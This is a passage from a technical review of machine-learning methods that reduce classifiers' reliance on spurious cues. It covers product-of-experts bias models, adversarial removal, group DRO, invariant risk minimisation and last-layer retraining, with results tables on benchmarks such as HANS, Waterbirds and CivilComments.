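Ko and colleagues used a simple statistic as their bias model instead of a neural network: the share of training answers that fall in each sentence, which they call the answer prior. They tried the plain product and a variant from Clark and colleagues with a *learned weight*, in which $b_i$ becomes $b_i^{\,g(x)}$. As it trains, the main model also learns to compute the positive exponent $g(x)$ for each example. For comparison, they randomised BERT's position numbers while keeping them in ascending order.

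| Method | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.8 | 12.1 | 37.5 |
| Randomised positions | 80.7 | 34.6 | 50.5 |
| Plain product | 87.1 | 18.7 | 42.2 |
| Learned weight | 85.2 | 79.8 | 81.6 |

The last two rows differ so much because the plain product gives the prior far less weight than the learned version does. The paper sets $\log b_i$ to 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for all others. (True log-probabilities would be infinitely far apart, since no training answer lies in a later sentence.) The plain product therefore multiplies the odds of a first-sentence word by only $e^1 \approx 2.7$. The learned weight averaged 7.42, which corresponds to a factor of $e^{7.42}$, or nearly 1,700.

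In a passage with 30 words in the first sentence and 120 in the rest, a main model with no preference puts 20% of its probability on the first sentence. The plain product raises this to 40%, so the main model can still lower its loss a great deal by learning to favour the first sentence. A factor of 1,700 raises it to 99.8%, which leaves almost nothing to gain from favouring that sentence. The main model still has to learn which words within the sentence answer the question.

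The method can work here even though the cue was right for every training question. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) point out that if the bias model gives the correct label a probability of 1, the training signal is zero and the main model learns nothing. The answer prior never gives the correct answer a probability of 1, because it picks out only a sentence, not the answer within it.

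The learned weight probably grew so large because a prior that is never wrong can be relied on fully. The weight's size may matter more than how it varies from question to question. A plain product with a fixed weight of about 7 would test this.

The method also helped when all the training answers were in the second sentence, where it raised BERT's score from 43.1 to 80.4. It was less successful on news articles (NewsQA), where it raised the score from 28.0 to 44.5 after training on first-sentence answers. On the full SQuAD training set, the score was 88.4 with the learned weight and 88.6 with ordinary training, so using the method as a precaution would have barely lowered the score.

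Tran and Kretchmar (2023), in *Single-Sentence Reader*, found the same bias in six versions of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, which averaged 22.9 on answers outside the first sentence. Their system removes the position cue by rewriting each sentence so that it makes sense alone, looking for an answer in each one separately, and returning the answer with the highest probability. It scored 50.8 at first because the models had never learned to give low probabilities to irrelevant sentences. Adding training questions that the sentence could not answer raised the score to 73.4, against 89.8 for the same models after training on random questions. With the base version of BERT, the system scored 68.4, compared with 79.8 for the learned weight on nearly the same questions.

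### Gains and costs in language inference

Bias models can also target the cues in natural language inference data. The table shows BERT's accuracy (%) after training on MNLI with a bias model for word overlap. HANS is the shifted test for this cue, and a model that always predicts "entailment" would score 50% on it.

| Method | Source | HANS, before | HANS, after | MNLI, before | MNLI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
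| Plain product | Clark | 62.4 | 67.9 | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Plain product | Karimi Mahabadi | 61.9 | 66.3 | 84.5 | 84.2 |
| Learned weight | Clark | 62.4 | 64.0 | 84.2 | 84.3 |
| Weighted loss | Clark | 62.4 | 69.2 | 84.2 | 83.5 |
| Debiased focal loss | Karimi Mahabadi | 61.9 | 69.3 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| Confidence regularisation | Utama | 61.1 | 69.1 | 84.3 | 84.3 |

The weighted loss multiplies each example's ordinary loss by $1 - b_y$, where $b_y$ is the bias model's probability for the correct label. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, raise this factor to a power, usually 2, and call the result the debiased focal loss. With a power of 2, an example's loss is multiplied by 0.01 if $b_y = 0.9$ and by 0.81 if $b_y = 0.1$. These simpler methods did slightly better on HANS than the product of experts.

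All the gains are small compared with the 100% that BERT reached after training on HANS-like examples. But that training requires someone to write examples in which the cue fails, while a bias model requires only a description of the cue.

The improvement also varies by type of example, which the average doesn't show. He et al. arrived at the same product by training the main model on what the bias model leaves unexplained. On HANS pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, F1 rose from 7.8 to 70.9 when the hypothesis rearranged the premise's words, but only from 0.4 to 41.2 when it was an unbroken run of them. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7%.

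The main model loses accuracy on the original test partly because it gives up a useful cue, and partly because it learns little from examples that the cue already solves, which in effect leaves it with less training data. Deleting those examples lowers accuracy much more. When He and colleagues removed every example that a hypothesis-only model got right, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell to 65.5%, compared with 84.3% when they instead multiplied the two models' predicted probabilities during training.

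Weaker models lose more accuracy under this training. He and colleagues tested one model that compares the words of the two sentences without using their order, and its accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.2% to 58.8%. This model can do little except compare words, so it has little left to learn once the bias model accounts for word overlap.

### When the bias model does not fit

A product of experts guards only against the cue that the bias model captures. With a hypothesis-only bias model, Karimi Mahabadi et al. improved BERT's accuracy on the hard part of MNLI from 77.6% to 79.2%, but its score on HANS fell from 61.9% to 60.4%. Using two bias models at once gave 78.6% on the hard part of MNLI and 68.0% on HANS. However, He et al. found large gains on HANS with a hypothesis-only bias model. Scores on HANS vary widely between training runs, which may account for part of the disagreement.

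The independence assumption can fail too. Clark and colleagues added a token to each MNLI hypothesis that usually indicated the correct label, and a second token that showed whether the first was reliable. The bias model saw only the first. On examples where the first token was random, the main model trained with the product gave the label it indicated a probability of 22.5%, whereas a model that ignored the token would have given 33%. The main model had learned to offset the bias model's errors on these examples, and it still did so at test time, when the bias model was gone. The learned weight fixed this by dropping to zero whenever the bias model was useless, and the probability rose to 34.5%.

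But the main model can also set the learned weight near zero and learn the cue itself. This happened on Adversarial SQuAD, where each passage contains an added sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. The weight averaged 0.13 and F1 stayed at about 42. Clark and colleagues then added a penalty that forces the bias model to have an effect. The weight rose to 5.16 and F1 to 51.8, while F1 on ordinary SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 75.9. They chose the penalty's strength on the test set, so the gain is probably overstated. A practitioner who knows the cue but has no shifted test set could not tune the penalty this way.

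### Lowering confidence

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, tried to keep the signal from examples that the cue solves. They first train an ordinary "teacher" model, then train the main model to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Before that, they flatten the teacher's probabilities $t_j$ on examples that the bias model predicts well:

$$t'_j = \frac{t_j^{\,1-b_y}}{\sum_k t_k^{\,1-b_y}}.$$

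If the teacher's probabilities are (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and the bias model gives the correct label a probability of $b_y = 0.8$, the new target is (0.47, 0.26, 0.26). The correct label is still the most likely, so the main model learns from the example without being trained to be certain. If $b_y$ is close to 0, the target hardly changes.

This *confidence regularisation* scored 69.1% on HANS, against 69.2% for the product in the same experiments, without losing accuracy on MNLI. Some of the gain comes from distillation rather than the bias model, since training on the teacher's unflattened probabilities raised the HANS score from 61.1% to 64.4%.

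The method did poorly at recognising duplicate questions from the website Quora. In the shifted test for this task, PAWS, most pairs share nearly all their words but are not duplicates.

| Method | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Product of experts | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | 91.0% | 19.8% |

The bias model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of the Quora examples, compared with 12% of the MNLI examples. More than half of the Quora targets were therefore nearly flat, and the main model learned little from them. The product did better on non-duplicates, but largely because it answered "not a duplicate" more often. Utama and colleagues got their best result after adding 2,500 PAWS examples to the training data. Confidence regularisation then reached 77.1% overall, compared with 71.6% for ordinary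 training.

Recent work still relies on bias models. *DBR* (2025), a regularisation method for language-understanding models, uses a one-layer network as its bias model and trains it for a single pass over at most 3,000 examples, so that it learns little beyond a few telltale words.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reports that a small transformer's agreement with a hypothesis-only bias model fell from 49.9% to 45.0% on SNLI, while its accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%. This is weak evidence for the product of experts, partly because the paper's method is a weighted loss, despite the title. The loss gives less weight to every example on which the bias model is confident, including those where the bias model is wrong and the main model could learn not to trust the cue. The paper also gives two different accuracies for the bias model,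 57.7% and 45.8%, and lower agreement with that model does not establish higher accuracy where the cue misleads.

### Removing the cue from the network's vectors

Adversarial removal uses no bias model in the loss. An encoder $h$ turns the input $x$ into a vector, a classifier $c$ predicts the label $y$ from that vector, and a second classifier $a$, the adversary, tries to predict the cue $z$ from it. The adversary minimises its own loss, while the encoder and classifier minimise

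$$L(c(h(x)), y) - \lambda\,L(a(h(x)), z),$$

so the encoder benefits when the adversary does badly. In practice, a *gradient reversal layer* between encoder and adversary passes the vector on unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back.

An encoder can keep information about a cue even when the adversary trained to detect it does no better than guessing. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, as inferred from dialect and location. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, with guessing at 50%. They then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier with the same architecture as the adversary. It recovered race 56.0% of the time, or 59.7% on new tweets, compared with 64.5% without any removal. In three other settings,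 a fresh classifier was right 57% to 63% of the time. The encoder is trained only to make its current adversary fail, which it can do without deleting the information. Larger adversaries and groups of adversaries helped, but none removed all of the information.

In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) applied the method to SNLI, with an adversary that predicted the label from the hypothesis vector. A fresh classifier again did almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. On the hard part of SNLI, where removing the cue should help, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 66.3%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported that the product of experts raised the same kind of model's accuracy on the hard part from 68.9% to 73.7%, but lowered its accuracy on the ordinary test from 84.2% to 80.4%.

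The difference arises because removing a cue can also remove part of a sentence's meaning. In SNLI, the word "sleeping" is a sign of contradiction, but to compare a hypothesis about sleeping with its premise, a classifier needs a vector that records that someone is asleep. The product leaves the word available and changes only how much relying on it lowers the training loss.

Removing the cue from the vector also limits accuracy whenever the cue predicts the label in the training data. Suppose two classes are equally common and the cue matches the label 90% of the time. A perfect classifier's answers would also match the cue 90% of the time, so they would not be independent of it. If the vector contained no information about the cue, accuracy on these data could not exceed 60%. Researchers can avoid this by training the adversary on data balanced so that the cue does not predict the label,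 or by requiring the vector to be independent of the cue only within each class.

### Cancer tests confounded by sex and GC bias

*Bridging the Generalization Gap* (Liu, Kannan and colleagues, 2018) tested adversarial removal on DNA fragments from the blood of 520 cancer patients and 214 healthy people. Each person's data consisted of 61,775 counts of fragments from successive stretches of the genome. In the first experiment, the researchers made sex a confounder by creating training sets in which most cancer patients were women and most healthy people were men. In the second, the confounder was GC bias, the tendency of laboratory methods to recover too many or too few GC-rich fragments from a sample.

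They compared a small neural network with and without an adversary, and logistic regression with and without a linear method called ONION. ONION finds the direction $w$ in the data $X$ that varies most closely with the confounder and subtracts it, replacing $X$ with $X - Xww^\top$. Neither correction requires a new patient's sex. The table gives the AUROC on the whole test set and on a subset chosen to have the same confounding as the training set.

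| Method | Sex: whole | Sex: confounded | GC bias: whole | GC bias: confounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Logistic regression with ONION | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Neural network with adversary | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Correction from domain knowledge | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The last row shows logistic regression after the researchers left out the sex chromosomes or applied a standard correction for GC bias. Without either change, logistic regression scored 1.00 on the sex-confounded test and 0.59 on the whole test set. Ordinary cross-validation would have given a score like the first.

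The adversary clearly helped when the cue was sex. With GC bias as the cue, the gain of 0.04 was smaller than the variation between the five test folds, and the network still did better when GC bias pointed to the right answer.

ONION seems to be the better method, but it also seems to have overcorrected for sex. A model that ignored sex should score about the same on both test sets, as the one without sex chromosomes did, but ONION's score dropped from 0.91 to 0.68. This suggests that it counted being female as evidence against cancer. Its high score on the whole test set may therefore depend on that set's mix of patients. The results for GC bias, 0.93 and 0.88, do not have this problem and are close to those of the standard correction.

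### Can any method erase a cue completely?

Later studies confirm that adversarial removal is incomplete. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) concludes that gradient reversal and kernel methods, which measure similarity between examples nonlinearly, do not fully remove the protected information, and it calls the general problem largely open. Linear methods such as ONION have exact solutions in some settings, but a nonlinear classifier can often still recover the information they target.

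Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, reached the same conclusion about earlier methods, including ones that fine-tune the whole language model. Their method replaces the adversary with a direct measure of statistical dependence, which is zero only if the vector and the attribute are independent. It lowers this dependence over several rounds while preserving the vector's dependence on the label. In their experiments, which included hiding gender in short biographies while predicting profession, it kept more task accuracy than the other methods at every level of erasure. Erasure reduced accuracy less with vectors from more capable language models, which better separate information about the attribute from information about the label.

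Erasing a cue completely is a stricter goal than avoiding a shortcut, because a network can encode a cue without using it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that training with the product of experts, the debiased focal loss or confidence regularisation makes the bias more accessible in the model, even though these methods were designed to reduce the model's reliance on it. If someone later trains a new classifier on such a model's vectors with ordinary data, the shortcut could easily return.

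## Do reweighting, retraining and regularisation make classifiers robust?

Average accuracy can hide a shortcut almost completely. Suppose a cue points to the right class in 950 of 1,000 test examples, and a classifier gets 2% of those wrong and 60% of the other 50. It makes 19 + 30 = 49 errors, so its average error is 4.9%. A second classifier that gets 5% wrong in both groups makes 50 errors, so its average error is slightly higher, although the first fails twelve times as often when the cue misleads. The worst-group error is 60% for the first classifier and 5% for the second, so this measure correctly ranks the second as more robust.

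Research on general remedies therefore reports worst-group accuracy, usually on the same four datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Cue | Smallest group in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 56 waterbirds on land, of 4,795 images |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 1,387 blond men, of 162,770 images |
| MNLI | relation between two sentences | negation words | 1,521 entailments with negation, of 206,175 pairs |
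| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | mention of a demographic group | 16 overlapping groups |

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all training examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which lowers the highest average loss of any group:

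$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. A group is a combination of class and cue value, such as waterbirds on land. The method requires the group of every training example, but the trained classifier can classify new examples without it.

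An earlier algorithm picked the worst group at every step, which sometimes made training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight $q_g$ and change the weights gradually. With a batch that contains every group, one step is

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q \ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta_q \ell_h}},\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla \ell_g,$$

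where $\ell_g$ is the group's average loss and the two $\eta$s are step sizes. If two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.1 and 2, then with $\eta_q = 0.5$ a single step changes the weights to 0.28 and 0.72.

This method can fail when a large network memorises its training data. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so it is already close to optimal for both objectives and the weights have almost no effect. But memorising 56 training images of waterbirds on land does not help the network classify new ones. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent for ordinary training and group DRO.

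| Settings | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, DRO | MNLI, ordinary | MNLI, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, trained to convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

"Strong" here means 1,000 to 10,000 times the default weight decay. At that strength, or after only a few passes through the data, the network cannot fit every training example, so the objective determines which ones it fits. On Waterbirds with strong weight decay, ordinary training fitted 35.7% of the worst group's training examples, while group DRO fitted 97.5%. Under default settings, group DRO was still 17 points better than ordinary training on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues describe it as no better under those settings.

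Models also generalise worse on small groups than on large ones. To compensate, the researchers added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. On Waterbirds with strong weight decay, this term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

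### Is balancing the groups enough?

A simpler method than adaptive weights may be enough for most of these datasets. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) randomly deleted training examples until every group was the same size as the smallest. This left 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for their own run of group DRO. Averaged over all four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 78.8% with deletion and 80.5% with group DRO. Each pass through the data took 5 minutes with deletion and 39 with group DRO.

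Most of group DRO's lead came from MNLI, where it scored 78.0%, compared with 68.9% for deletion. Only 7% of MNLI pairs contain one of the negation words, but balancing the six groups discards 96% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the harm from losing so much data cancels the benefit of removing such a mild cue.

Another simple method keeps all the data but samples every group equally often. It averaged 78.4%, but lost 12 points without early stopping or strong weight decay, while deletion lost 1.5 points. Theory for linear models suggests that this is because long training approaches the max-margin classifier, which depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. Sampling some examples more often does not change which ones are nearest, but deletion removes some of them.

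### Features that work in every environment

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses differences between data sources instead of labels for the cue. In its example, a classifier distinguishes cows from camels, and 80% of the cows in one country's photos stand on green pasture, compared with 90% in another's. If 20% of the camels stand on green in the first country and 10% in the second, green is evidence for "cow" with log-odds of $\ln 4 = 1.39$ and $\ln 9 = 2.20$ respectively. So no single weight on the background is best in both countries, whereas the animal's shape has the same relation to the label everywhere.

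Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore looks for a representation on which one final classifier is optimal in every source, or *environment*. The practical version, IRMv1, minimises

$$\sum_e \Big[R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \big(\nabla_{w|w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the classifier's output and $R^e$ its average loss in environment $e$. The gradient measures whether scaling the output up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the classifier is not optimal there and pays a penalty.

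Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) has weak guarantees. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that in a linear model with unlimited data, IRM finds the right classifier only if there are more environments than dimensions of unreliable features. Otherwise, a classifier that uses only unreliable features can have a lower loss than the intended one. Images or texts can have thousands of such dimensions, but few datasets have thousands of environments. In the nonlinear case, a classifier can nearly satisfy the objective and behave almost perfectly on the training environments, yet have almost zero accuracy in environments where the unreliable features' correlation with the label reverses.

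*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) found that IRMv1 can miss the invariant solution even on very simple problems, and can then generalise worse than ordinary training. Experiments are consistent with this theoretical result. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a case study in natural language inference where IRM added little to ordinary training. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), which proposes a replacement, concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve the intended invariance.

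### Finding the exceptions without group labels

Labelling the background of every photo is expensive. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) instead rely on the observation that networks learn easy cues first. They train an ordinary network briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second network on the same data with each of those examples repeated a tunable number of times. On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19% of its errors but only 1.2% of the training data.

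Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks side by side and deliberately make one of them biased. Its loss is $(1-p_y^q)/q$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient is the usual one multiplied by $p_y^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an example at $p_y = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its gradient and one at 0.1 keeps only 20%, so the network concentrates on what it already finds easy. The second network weights each example by

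$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D},$$

where $\ell_B$ is the biased network's loss and $\ell_D$ its own. An example that follows the cue might have losses of 0.05 and 0.5, for a weight of 0.09. An exception with losses of 3 and 1 would get 0.75. Unlike the bias models in the previous section, the biased network is not limited to a cue that someone has named.

Nam and colleagues tested this on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training images. Accuracy on balanced test data rose from 35.3% to 63.4%, compared with 59.7% for group DRO. They also showed that the assumption about easy cues matters. With a 99% match, a network trained to recognise digits scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after training on balanced data. When the task was to name the colour and the digit was the misleading cue, accuracy stayed at 99.97%. If a cue is harder to learn than the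 task, these methods would therefore find little, but the cue would also do little harm.

Researchers still use group labels to choose the settings for both methods. The table shows how worst-group accuracy changed when Liu and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned with group labels | Without | CelebA, tuned with group labels | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
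| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

A few labels can be enough, since Just Train Twice reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 labelled validation images. But someone has to know which cue to label. Idrissi and colleagues found that when neither method was tuned with group labels, Just Train Twice averaged 54.4% over the four datasets and ordinary training averaged 57.9%.

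### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier is a logistic regression on features from the earlier layers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network normally, discard this layer, and fit a new one on a small dataset with groups of equal size. They fit it ten times on different balanced subsets and average the weights. A penalty on the weights' absolute values removes unhelpful features, and its strength is the only setting to tune.

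Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The method needs no group labels for the main training set, but it uses the validation set's group labels to train and tune the last layer. Training the last layer on the original training data worked less well than using held-out data.

If a new last layer is enough to fix a classifier, the network had already learned the core feature but was giving it too little weight. This may also explain many of the failures described earlier. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% after they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

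That network had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, so it may already have learned features useful for recognising birds. A harder test used networks trained from scratch on pairs of stacked images, with an easy digit on top and a harder picture below. When the digit predicted every label, the networks did not use the lower picture, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments, and worst-group accuracy was 0%. Training a new last layer still recovered high accuracy when the lower picture was another digit or an item of clothing. It failed when the lower picture was a photo of a car or truck, but worked there too once the digit predicted the wrong label in 1% of the training examples.

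Last-layer retraining can make a classifier use a feature that it represents but ignores, but it cannot restore a feature that earlier layers have discarded. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that early layers contribute most to encoding the shortcut, while late layers contribute most to losing the core feature. In Kirichenko and colleagues' texture experiment, a standard network followed shape on 21% of images with conflicting shape and texture. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81%.

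### Do the rankings hold up?

The next table gives worst-group accuracies in percent. In cells with two figures, the first is from Liu and colleagues and the second is from Idrissi and colleagues, who tried 50 combinations of settings for each method.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6 / 85.5 | 47.2 / 79.7 | 67.9 / 67.6 | 57.4 / 61.3 |
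| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 / 85.6 | 81.1 / 75.6 | 72.6 / 67.5 | 69.3 / 67.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 / 87.1 | 88.9 / 86.9 | 77.7 / 78.0 | 69.9 / 69.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

Just Train Twice improves on ordinary training by an average of 16 points in the first set of figures and 0.6 points in the second. Most of the difference arises because ordinary training did far better on the two image datasets when Idrissi and colleagues tuned it carefully for the worst group. Group DRO's advantage also shrinks but remains substantial. Later papers often repeat the older numbers, as *SAGE* (2026) does for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and CelebA.

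Recent comparisons differ on which method works best. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO usually beat last-layer retraining, probably because it can change the whole network and uses all the training data. But group DRO often needed several hundred passes through the data, while last-layer retraining needed a few. In *UNMASK*, last-layer retraining was best on CivilComments, with a worst-group accuracy of 72% for both BERT and RoBERTa, and a variant of the product of experts was best on HANS.

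*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) also found that no earlier method was consistently best in natural language inference. Group DRO was the best of those that use group labels. The paper's own method, which doesn't use group labels, scored 3.9% higher on shifted data, but this result still needs independent confirmation.

How much a method can help depends on how strongly the cue correlates with the label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) varied how often a cue accompanied the label in altered images of digits, then tested on data where the link was reversed. When the cue accompanied the label up to 85% of the time, no method did much better than ordinary training. At 98%, the best methods, including plain rebalancing, gained 25 to 30 points of AUROC. Results on real chest X-rays were more variable. A benchmark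 with an extreme correlation can therefore make a method look more useful than it would be when the correlation is weaker.

### Weight decay, early stopping, dropout and pretraining

General regularisers such as weight decay and early stopping require no knowledge of the shortcut cue, but they can increase a classifier's reliance on it. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with ordinary training on Waterbirds, strong weight decay lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%, and early stopping lowered it to 6.7%.

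We would expect this from the mechanisms described earlier. Stopping training early can prevent a network from correcting its initial reliance on an easy cue. Weight decay penalises large weights, and Nagarajan and colleagues showed that a classifier can need smaller weights when it relies on the shortcut.

Idrissi and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. On CelebA, with the same weight decay of 0.1, their ordinary training reached 79.7% instead of 37.8%. They also tuned the learning rate and batch size, and stopped training when worst-group validation accuracy was highest. Regularisation can therefore help ordinary training when group labels guide it, but the same weight decay may do harm without that guidance.

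*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) demonstrated that even when regularisation suppresses a shortcut, it can suppress the core feature too. The strongest evidence for weight decay in sequence models is still its partial success against the length shortcut in recurrent networks.

There is less evidence on dropout, and it is mostly negative. Dropout made no difference to the length shortcut or to gradient starvation in the experiments described earlier. Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT with its default dropout, and the model still reached only 65.7% accuracy on the MNLI group where it did worst.

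Pretraining has worked better, at least against word overlap. In *UNMASK*, RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning, 22 points more than BERT. The two have similar architectures, but RoBERTa was pretrained on much more text. The benefit does not extend to every cue. On CivilComments, a pretrained BERT had a worst-group accuracy of 44.8%, compared with 42.2% for a network of similar size trained from scratch, and some other models did worse with pretraining than without it.

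### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Those CivilComments figures come from *Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether generative classifiers are less prone to shortcuts than discriminative ones, as earlier work, mostly on images, had suggested. A discriminative classifier estimates the probability of the label given the text. A generative one estimates the probability of the text given each label, then picks the label that makes the text most likely.

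The cleanest experiment used artificial data with a core feature, a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time, and noise. The two networks had 17,410 and 18,440 parameters and were trained the same way. The generative network had lower worst-group accuracy at every amount of data tested. Its accuracy fell almost to chance as the number of noise features grew, while the discriminative network's accuracy fell only slightly. A generative model has to model the whole input, including the parts irrelevant to the label.

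Kasa and colleagues had a language model rewrite film reviews as Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the training data, 90% of positive reviews were in slang and 90% of negative ones were in Shakespearean English. BERT and a generative GPT-2 classifier both had an overall accuracy of about 90%, but on the worst combination of style and sentiment, BERT scored about 27% and GPT-2 almost zero. A generative classifier adds up evidence from every word, which may make it especially vulnerable to compositional cues. If the style makes each of 40 words only 1.1 times as likely under one label, the 40 words together are about 45 times as likely under that label.

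BERT and GPT-2 differ in more than their training objective, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. A closer comparison is possible on CivilComments, because Kasa and colleagues also trained GPT-2 with the label after the text instead of before it. That model also learns to predict the text, but it classifies by predicting the label directly. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

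| Model | Medium, from scratch | Large, from scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 43.3 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-2, label before the text | 27.1 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| GPT-2, label after the text | 52.9 | 54.0 | 40.6 |

Putting the label last helped at every size, so how a model turns its predictions into a label seems to matter more than whether it learned to generate text. All the language experiments used a single random seed, so small differences are unreliable.

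Some of the low scores may also have little to do with demographic cues. The smallest generative GPT-2 had an overall accuracy of 88.6% and a weighted F1 of 0.833, exactly what a model would score by calling every comment non-toxic. Such a model fails on toxic comments about every group, but Kasa and colleagues describe this GPT-2's worst-group accuracy of zero as complete failure on the hardest demographic subgroup. Liu and colleagues had already noted that balancing the two labels, without using the demographic groups, matches group DRO on this dataset.

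### Several shortcuts at once

In Waterbirds, landbirds make up 77% of the training images, and Lim and colleagues found that this majority acts as a second shortcut beside the background. About half of the errors that Just Train Twice collected were waterbirds on water, which fits this finding because the background matches the class but the class is rare. When Liu and colleagues left these images out of the set to be repeated, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Part of the method's success on this test of background bias therefore came from correcting class imbalance.

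Group methods become harder to use as the number of cues grows. Two classes and two cues with two values each make eight groups. If each cue is right 95% of the time and they err independently, both are wrong in only about 2 or 3 examples per 1,000. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* argues that group methods scale badly for this reason, and that even when small groups are labelled correctly, their few examples rarely cover the variety within the group.

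Correcting for one cue can also make a classifier rely more on another, because it may replace the lost cue with the next-easiest one instead of the core feature. This may have happened in the antibody experiment described earlier, where shifting the training sequences worsened predictions for one antibody until the researchers also removed the composition signal.

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested corrections on UrbanCars, a set of car photos in which both the background and a nearby object are misleading cues. In the worst combination of class and cues, an uncorrected linear classifier scored 38.7%, and every method that relied on a language model to name the cue scored lower. The paper's own method reached 81.2%, against 61.3% for the best competitor. Correction can therefore help with simultaneous shortcuts, but a method that works on one cue may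 do worse than no correction when there are two.

### What carries over to DNA and position

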